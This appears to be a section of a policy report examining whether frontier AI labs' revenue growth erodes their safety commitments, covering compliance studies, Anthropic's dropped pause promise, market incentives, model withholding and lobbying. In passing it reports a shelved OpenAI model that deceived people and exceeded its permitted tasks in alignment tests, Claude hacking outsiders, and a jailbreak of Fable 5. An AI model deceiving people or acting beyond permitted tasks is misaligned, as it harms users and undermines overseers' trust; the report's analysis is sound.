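The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They scored the public behavior of 16 companies against eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

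The study counted only what companies disclosed, so the 11 companies with zeros may still have protected their models. A company might keep good security secret to avoid helping attackers. But the public has little reason to rely on a promise that no outsider can check.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The grades cover a company's general conduct as well as its promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed the documents themselves, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

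Labs can fall short without breaking a dramatic promise. In 2025, Google and xAI were both trying to catch up with OpenAI, and each let customers use a new model before outsiders could read how the company had tested it. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before it published the model's safety document. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI put Grok 4 on sale in July and published its safety document in August.

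All this evidence dates from before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and none of the studies followed the same companies for long enough to show whether they kept fewer promises as they earned more. But companies with high AI revenue did relatively well in all of the rankings. This doesn't mean that revenue made them careful, because large companies can afford to test and document more, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had safety-minded founders. It is still evidence against a simple rule that labs keep fewer commitments as their sales grow.

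### Whether revenue caused the changes

The table below lists the main changes alongside each company's revenue and position at the time. The earlier figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are run-rate estimates from the companies or the press.

| Date | Change | Annual revenue rate ($ billion) | Competitive position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | 0.1 | Well behind OpenAI |
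| Dec. 2023 | OpenAI sets risk limits for release | 1.6 | Clear leader |
| Oct. 2024 | Anthropic relaxes testing and adds its footnote on rivals | Under 1 | Among the best, strong in programming |
| Feb. 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards depend on others | 350 (all of Alphabet, 2024) | Catching up with OpenAI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | About 10 | Leading with consumers, rivals close in ability |
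| Feb. 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | 14 | Strong in programming, growing very fast |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives its trust more power over outside reviews | 46 (second quarter × 4) | Earning more than OpenAI |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI announces mandatory monitoring of its top models | Over 40 | Recovering lost ground |

Anthropic's revenue was about 140 times higher when it dropped its promise to pause than when it first made it. If revenue was the reason, promises that could reduce sales should have weakened, while those with less effect on sales survived. That is roughly what happened at Anthropic, which gave up promises to stop training or delay a release and added reports, outside reviews and powers for its trust. But a lab worried only about falling behind its rivals would have done the same, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

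Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all adopted clauses about rivals between October 2024 and April 2025. Their revenue at the time ranged from under $1 billion to $350 billion, though most of Google's came from advertising. All three faced a narrowing gap between the leading labs, and DeepSeek joined the competition midway through that period. Faster rivals therefore explain these clauses better than revenue does. Meta and xAI, which earned little from selling models, did not make stronger promises than the labs with large sales.

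The cost of a delay depends on both a lab's revenue and the share of customers who would leave. If the share of customers ready to leave Anthropic doubled between 2023 and 2026, the cost of a delay of the same length rose about 280-fold, nearly all of it because of revenue growth. So when Anthropic blamed "heightened competition", it may partly have been describing the effect of having much more revenue to lose.

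The absence of law explains less than Anthropic suggested. AI companies faced even fewer legal requirements in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, than in 2026, when a California law on frontier AI was in force and the European Union had drawn up a code of practice for the most capable models. Anthropic may have expected governments to require similar pauses from everyone and given up hope when they didn't, which would explain the timing in a way that the lack of law alone does not.

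Better knowledge of the risks led to some of the changes. Anthropic found that nobody could reliably measure the safety margin it had promised in 2023, and it has had to redefine its threshold for automated research twice since February. But when a danger is hard to measure, that is normally a reason for more caution. It can justify replacing a bad test with a better one, but not removing the duty to pause when the better test shows danger.

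The original promise may also have been unworkable for a single company. For AI that could take over the work of leading research teams, Anthropic now thinks a developer would probably need security strong enough to resist well-funded professional attackers, including some states. A lab that built this security alone might spend years on it while others moved ahead. This problem was known before 2026. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes the same situation, in which every developer would gain from cooperation but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

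By 2026 the promise to pause was close to taking effect. On February 10, two weeks before it published the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automated research, though it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below it. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the danger is distant, but by February 2026 the danger was near, rivals were close behind, and a pause would have interrupted a business that was growing more than tenfold a year. Revenue probably made the promise harder to keep, but the approaching threshold and the rivals better explain why Anthropic gave it up when it did.

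OpenAI's monitoring is the best evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety. OpenAI accepted a large cost while it was earning less than Anthropic and needed investors' money. If a quarter of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 went on jobs that need monitoring, the 20% overhead would come to $2.5 billion a year. But OpenAI accepted this cost after a public and embarrassing failure. A lab also has commercial reasons to stop its models from hacking other companies, because the victims can sue and customers may leave. Monitoring therefore served OpenAI's commercial interests as well as safety, which would not be true of delaying a model that would sell well.

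### What makes a promise costly to break

A lab with no conscience at all would still keep a promise if breaking it cost too much. Let G be what the lab gains by breaking the promise, d the chance that someone finds out, and C what the lab loses if they do. Keeping the promise pays if

d × C > G.

At a 10% switching rate, skipping a quarter's delay would have saved Anthropic about $46 million in sales in early 2025 and about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If outsiders had an even chance of finding out, the penalty would have had to exceed $92 million in 2025 and $2.8 billion in 2026 to outweigh those sales. A fixed penalty therefore deters a lab less as it grows, although some other consequences of being caught grow more serious too.

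California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. That is more than the $1.4 billion loss in the example but less than the $2.8 billion needed if violations had an even chance of discovery. OpenAI responded to both sets of rules in May with a separate document, and wrote in OpenAI (2026) that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, has no penalties.

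Raising the chance that a broken commitment is discovered can deter labs as much as raising the penalty. Precise promises help, because people can see when a lab breaks them. So do embedded evaluators and employees who can speak freely. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. It shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, though until July it shared them with all staff who had ordinary clearance. The company had good security reasons for the change, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

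None of this helps much if a lab can rewrite the promise first. California lets companies change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain why. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect, and it published five versions between February and July 2026. A lab that wanted outsiders to rely on its promises could agree to wait six months before any weaker rule took effect. That would prevent it from dropping a promise as soon as keeping it became expensive.

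## When customers reward caution and when companies paid for it

Penalties are only one reason for a lab to be careful. Customers may pay more for a dependable model, researchers may prefer to work for a company they respect, and accidents lead to lawsuits. If these incentives were large enough, a growing business would become more cautious without anyone forcing it to.

### What business customers pay for

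A bank that lets a chatbot answer its customers will suffer if the model gives them wrong legal advice, so it has a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. CNAS expects companies and governments to avoid risk more than consumers do. Consumers often can't tell how safe a model is, and much of the harm they could do with it would fall on other people. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

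Customers' actual choices are weaker evidence that they reward caution. Dubach names Pfizer, United Airlines, Novo Nordisk and the insurer AIG among Anthropic's customers, and describes their deals as ordinary contracts that Anthropic won in competition with other vendors. AIG reported that Claude made some of its underwriting work eight to ten times faster. PitchBook attributes Anthropic's position to its programming tool, Claude Code, which it says has 54% of the business market for AI coding and would be hard to replace.

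Safety may still have helped Anthropic win these contracts. A large company probably rules out any supplier that fails its security and legal checks, then picks the most useful of the rest. A lab selling to such customers therefore has to pass the checks, but gains little by doing better than they require.

### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety a market like this would produce. In his model, one supplier sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each agency then bargains with the supplier over the fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and chooses how much to sell. When the chatbot makes a mistake, the agency faces fines or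 damage to its reputation.

An agency's cost for each sale is

a + b / S^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the accident costs, S is the total amount of useful safety training and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If λ is the price of training data and A is how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per sale rises, the agency keeps adding training until

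S = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Safety therefore rises with the agency's accident costs and falls with the price of data. With β = 1, an agency would choose twice as much safety if its accident costs quadrupled.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors. The agency gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because they only move from one agency to another. The size of this effect depends on the number of agencies and the similarity of their products, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The figures below apply Tsoy's formulas to five agencies, with β = 1.

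| Similarity of products | Safety compared with the level that maximizes industry profit | Safety compared with the level best for the industry and its customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% above | 3% below |
| 0.8 | 91% above | 9% above |

More competition can also reduce safety. It cuts each agency's sales, so each one saves less money by reducing accidents. At a similarity of 0.5, going from two agencies to five lowers the safety each one chooses by about 17%.

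The supplier, by contrast, collects too little safety data, because its safety work improves the chatbot for every agency but its fees return only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, and its general training data is less useful to the agencies than their own (a transfer value of 0.5 in Tsoy's model). If it charges by subscription and the agencies still do some safety training themselves, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, it collects about 18%, because a fee on every token also makes the agencies' sales more expensive and leaves less for the supplier to share. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. The agencies would gain if they all paid the supplier to do more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

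Tsoy also considers a market with several suppliers. If changing supplier is costly, competition lowers fees but leaves spending on safety the same, because an agency gains just as much from avoiding an accident whichever supplier it uses. On this account, competition between labs would not affect everyday safety. Tsoy expects agencies that switch to an open-weight model to end up with less safety overall, because they lose the benefit of the supplier's training.

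Making the supplier share the existing liability wouldn't help either, since the supplier would raise its fees to cover the cost. New liability does lead to more safety work when training can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise it mainly makes the business less profitable, and everyone in it spends less.

The model has two limits that matter for frontier labs. It covers common errors such as bad advice and offensive language, but not catastrophes. It also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful. That may be true of a travel chatbot, but Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block some legitimate research. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

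A buyer also cares only about the harm it would have to pay for. With β = 1, a firm that bears a hundredth of the damage chooses a tenth of the safety it would choose if it bore all the damage. A drug company would pay for a model that doesn't invent trial results, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus, because the victims could be anyone. It has even less reason to want its supplier to release models more slowly.

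### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic hopes rivals will copy its safety practices to compete for customers, staff or reputation, which would improve safety beyond what its own customers would pay for. It expects this race to the top to counteract a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts safety because its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes three ways he thinks this happens: Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use, its reputation attracts good people, and its reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry.

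Amodei's main example is recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

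The mechanism is plausible, because few people can do this work and every lab wants them. Anthropic seems to have been good at attracting them. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, reports that 44 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine went the other way, and that Anthropic lost only two people when Meta was offering enormous pay. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he doesn't name a practice that another lab adopted because of his recruits.

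People also had a financial reason to join Anthropic, which was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One job applicant remembered an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety and its shares became worthless. Another person wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A company can use this question to look for people who would support a costly decision, but applicants can easily guess which answer it wants.

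Other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. Dubach points out that this doesn't prove they were copying Anthropic, because all the labs were under similar pressure from governments. Anthropic's decision to let in embedded evaluators is a better example of its influence. It committed to this on its own, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then encouraged similar steps across the industry. But other labs may have responded more to the government's request than to Anthropic's example. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

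Amodei admits that a careful lab also speeds up the field by leading it. But he thinks a race to the top can still work, though less strongly, when the careful lab is behind. If so, Anthropic could fall back somewhat without losing all its influence, which weakens the argument that it must stay at the frontier whatever the risk.

### Withholding Mythos

Amodei says Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. It did not offer a model of that class to everyone until June, about four months after it first had one. In the post that Constantin reports, Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

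Some of that time was probably not a sacrifice, because a lab always needs to test a new model before selling it. Anthropic could also use the model for its own research in the meantime. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although most customers couldn't buy Mythos for most of the quarter. The company might have earned even more with Mythos on sale.

Anthropic has usually been short of chips, which could explain why the decision cost so little. Fable 5.1, a later public version of Mythos, costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, which suggests it needs considerably more computing power. If Anthropic was already using all its chips to serve paying customers, selling Mythos would have meant serving fewer people with its other models, so the company would have lost much less by waiting than the demand for Mythos would suggest. No public figures show how many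 chips Anthropic had to spare that spring.

The announcement that Mythos was too good at hacking to release was also very good publicity. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought the truth was somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution. People in the industry had told him that Mythos was useful but "not magical". The publicity would have helped much less if the model had disappointed the partners who tried it, and those partners had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

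Legal exposure is the other possible motive, and events in June make it more convincing. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for approved organizations. Within about a week it shut off access to both, after the Trump administration put export controls on them. A jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls. Masnick reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about the jailbreak. If people could get around the safeguards so soon after four months of extra work, a release in February would have been riskier for the public and for Anthropic.

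The delay gave defenders a real but limited advantage. By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic's partners had perhaps six months after the April announcement to find and repair flaws before a rival model could exploit them almost as well. If Mythos had been on sale in February, customers would have paid for its benefit to themselves, but nobody was paying Anthropic to protect everyone else. The delay therefore goes beyond what Tsoy's model would lead us to expect, even if the company gave up less than Amodei suggests.

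### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

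OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, and it gave up whatever the model would have earned. But its customers did not wait long for a new model. They could use GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's fourth-quarter sales are not yet public. Its revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but that quarter ended two days after the news, too soon to measure what the decision cost.

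Caution and good business are hardest to separate in this case. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts would be the first to be harmed if the agent lied or did things nobody had asked for. Customers would eventually have stopped using such a model, and some might have sued. OpenAI had also been through the Hugging Face break-in in July. If a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests had caused another incident, the company would have found it very hard to defend the release in court or to the investors it was asking for money.

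The decision is still useful evidence despite those motives. OpenAI was losing money and trying to catch up with Anthropic, and a lab in a greater hurry could have released the model with a warning and repaired it later. The decision shows that a lab under financial pressure will sometimes hold back a model whose faults would hurt its own customers. It is much weaker evidence that a lab would hold back a model that works perfectly for its customers but is dangerous to everyone else.

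### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted a written promise that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost a contract that Huxiu puts at $200 million.

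In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department carried out its threat. Anthropic went to court. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely agreed with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By late October the dispute had lasted eight months.

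The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which earns that much in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate. Losing other federal agencies as customers cost it more, and the label could also put off private companies, particularly those that work for the military. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

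The decision made some people like Claude more, and its app reached first place in US app stores after the dispute. Axios concluded that neither this decision nor the limits on Mythos had clearly reduced Anthropic's overall revenue. But subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of that revenue, so new app users can account for only a small part of the company's growth in the spring.

The simplest explanation for the refusal is that Anthropic's leaders meant the two conditions, which they had written into their demands themselves. The refusal may also have pleased employees who would have objected to working on weapons or surveillance, and keeping them was worth a lot of money. Publicity is a poor explanation, because the department had threatened Anthropic with the label in advance, and the company could not have counted on winning enough new users to make up for a ban across the federal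 government. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the refusal either, because a $200 million contract would have used very little of Anthropic's computing power. Nor was the company avoiding a lawsuit, since the department was asking only for lawful uses.

That same month Amodei told Fortune (2026) that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," and that Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause in February. It was prepared to lose one large customer over how people used its models, but it would no longer promise to stop building more powerful ones. Losing a customer meant losing a known amount of revenue, whereas Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused.

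### Whether Anthropic gave up revenue

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In October, he had listed nine examples from the past year in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes both men's lists. The right-hand column below sorts Amodei's examples by the kind of loss they would cause.

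| Decision on Amodei's list | Likely cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos | Lost or postponed sales |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Lost sales to customers who find them annoying |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Lost government sales |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Lost sales |
| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | A smaller share for other owners, but no lost sales |
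| Supporting SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | Political trouble, and legal duties that rivals share |
| Supporting export controls | Political trouble, but also weaker Chinese rivals |
| Publishing long reports on its models' risks | Staff time, and material for critics |
| Publishing an essay on AI policy | Political trouble |

Only four of the nine involve turning down sales, and Amodei gave no figure for any of them. Refusing Chinese customers may be the most expensive, since it closes off a large market for as long as the policy lasts. But that policy is hard to separate from Anthropic's wish to keep its technology away from competitors, some of whom it has accused of copying Claude. The biological safeguards seem more like a real sacrifice, because Anthropic loses customers over them every day, they bring little publicity, and most of the people they protect don't buy Claude.

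Calvin had made his own list of nine things that he thought showed Anthropic was in a race. It included the company's compute deals, its heavy spending to speed up AI research, the end of its pause promise and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei called the first four of the nine ordinary business and defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policies as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled the last three better, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking of outsiders on a faulty setup.

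Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but he thinks the company was forced into several of them by other considerations, some of which the public couldn't see. Amodei also had a reason to stress the sacrifices when answering a critic. A few days later Anthropic was trying to sell shares, and Mowshowitz found that the company played down in its S-1 how much it would give up for safety.

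Amodei is right that Anthropic has turned down revenue more than once. His stronger claim, that it gave up large parts of its lead, depends almost entirely on Mythos. Anthropic made all these choices while its sales were growing faster than almost any company's before it, so these choices don't show what it would do if caution meant shrinking.

That could soon change. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it most needs to stop and work on safety. If its lead is already that short, the training delay of at least six weeks that it announced in November could put it behind its rivals, and would hurt it more than anything on Amodei's list.

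## How AI revenue changes the politics of regulation

A six-week delay is risky for a lab whose rivals keep going, but most of the risk disappears if the law makes every lab wait. Whether governments pass such laws depends partly on the AI companies. They now have enough money to fight regulation or campaign for it, and in 2026 they and their owners did both.

### Lobbying and election money

For companies of their size, frontier labs spend very little on lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Anthropic took in more than its $3.53 million lobbying bill in an hour of revenue. Gold reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta spent $5.9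 million in the third quarter. That is more than the two labs together spent in six months.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", because some election spending has supported regulation.

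Much larger sums go to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees focus on AI.

| Network | Known donors | What it wants | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and national rules that override state laws | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 |
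| Public First, with the nonprofit Public First Action | Anthropic ($40 million to the nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards | Over $80 million by June 2026, according to the nonprofit |

The figures for Leading the Future come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the total for the other side comes from *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic gave half of its $40 million in February and half in July. Anthropic (2026) states that Public First Action can use the money only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. But paying for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for its election work.

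Leading the Future's biggest donors are individuals, who benefit from AI revenue indirectly because higher sales make a lab more valuable and its owners richer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

The money achieved less than the donors probably hoped. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's slightly higher figures. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so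 the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation.

After that both networks became more careful. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest sum spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but Republicans did badly overall, so these defeats don't show that voters turned against candidates because of AI money. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

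The donors were following the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed much of the credit for defeating the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Brown won a seat again in 2026, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. The network did better in primaries, where fewer people vote.

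Political spending can also influence lawmakers without winning elections. White thinks much of the crypto groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody can count how often that happens.

### Growth, share prices and customers

Governments also have their own reasons to protect AI companies, including the economic growth that AI investment brings. In the third quarter of 2026, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, the fastest in a year, and investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). President Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well".

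The economy depends on AI less than these figures suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Some of this spending would have happened without the AI boom. The amount above the earlier trend is about 1.3% of GDP, and roughly 1 percentage point of that pays for imported equipment. Statisticians count imported equipment as investment but subtract it as imports, so it adds nothing to GDP. After also allowing for higher interest rates, Furman finds that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

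Rising share prices have had about as large an effect, because people spend more when their investments are worth more. Together, the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year, and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Furman got these results from a model the Federal Reserve uses, and he warns that it is only one model.

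Other economists think AI matters more. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) attributes most of the growth in both investment and consumer spending to AI, and warns that the economy is vulnerable if the bubble bursts. Slok's and Furman's figures aren't directly comparable, because Slok's is a contribution to recent growth and Furman's 0.3% is the total effect on the size of the economy after more than two years, but politicians are more likely to hear the larger figure.

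Share prices are probably a greater obstacle than data center construction to a law that slows AI research. Investors would lower their forecasts as soon as such a law looked likely to pass, while builders would keep finishing data centers for years. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out, so many people's retirement savings now depend on AI.

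The labs' customers give governments another reason to hesitate over regulation, since companies that have built Claude or ChatGPT into their work don't want to lose it. But customers' interests differ from the labs'. They have good reason to oppose the government suddenly forcing a lab to withdraw a model, because their own business may stop, as some of Anthropic's customers discovered when export controls cut off Fable 5. They have much less reason to oppose tests before release, because they can keep using the current model if the next one is delayed. Their influence is difficult to measure, because companies disclose their total lobbying spending but not how much goes to each subject.

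### Amodei's "trap"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argued that the money at stake makes AI very hard to restrain. He called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization struggles to impose any limits on it.

He argued that nobody can stop the technology. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will do so almost as quickly. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could make them keep an agreement. He thought a short delay was the most anyone could achieve. Democracies could keep advanced chips from their rivals, gain a lead of a few years, and use part of it to build AI more carefully under common rules. But US policymakers had rejected most of these modest measures, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that companies could earn from AI.

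Amodei gives a rough calculation for those trillions. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. If a company could do the same work for a fifth of the cost and had a quarter of the market, its annual revenue would be

$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion.

That is about 44 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. He also worried that data centers were tying the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He thought this explained why technology companies rarely criticized the government and why the government opposed regulating AI.

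Quartz accepted that the trap was real but pointed out that Amodei was "standing in it, collecting revenue". Amodei's essay also contains evidence against a simple version of his argument. He reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it publicly disagreed with the government about regulation and export controls, so speaking out had not frightened investors away. He also combines two obstacles that need different solutions, since either fear of China or the money AI earns could be enough to make lawmakers hesitate. If the obstacle is money, for example, they would hesitate even if China agreed to stop.

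### What he proposed in June

By June Amodei was more hopeful. Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency, and had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules, and compared AI to cars, drugs and airplanes. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it.

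Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release or reverse it. Labs would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. To prevent political favoritism, the government could not use its power for any other purpose.

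Amodei added measures for people who lose work to AI. Wage insurance would pay part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and companies that avoided layoffs could get tax breaks. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, governments might need to support many people's incomes long term. He suggested funding that support by taxing AI companies or capital gains, and these taxes would fall heavily on Anthropic and its shareholders.

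The plan would control releases more than it would slow research, because a lab could still use a blocked model internally. Amodei accepted that governments might need stronger measures if AI became a threat to humanity as a whole. In January he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking the industry to slow down together.

### Why success also attracts regulation

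Amodei thought lawmakers had become more willing to act, partly because AI revenue had grown. In 2023 many of them saw AI as the latest consumer app, and claims that it would transform the world were easy to dismiss. Anthropic now earns in about 14 hours what it earned in all of 2023. A politician who hears that AI could replace many workers can look at what companies already pay for it. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful but doesn't show that it is dangerous, and Amodei gave more weight to the security flaws Mythos had found.

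Large revenue can also bring a company under the law. The California and New York laws do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, a level Anthropic has passed. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and the American Action Forum, a nonprofit that POGO cites, classes about half as attempts to reduce harm. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the midterms, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" they would receive.

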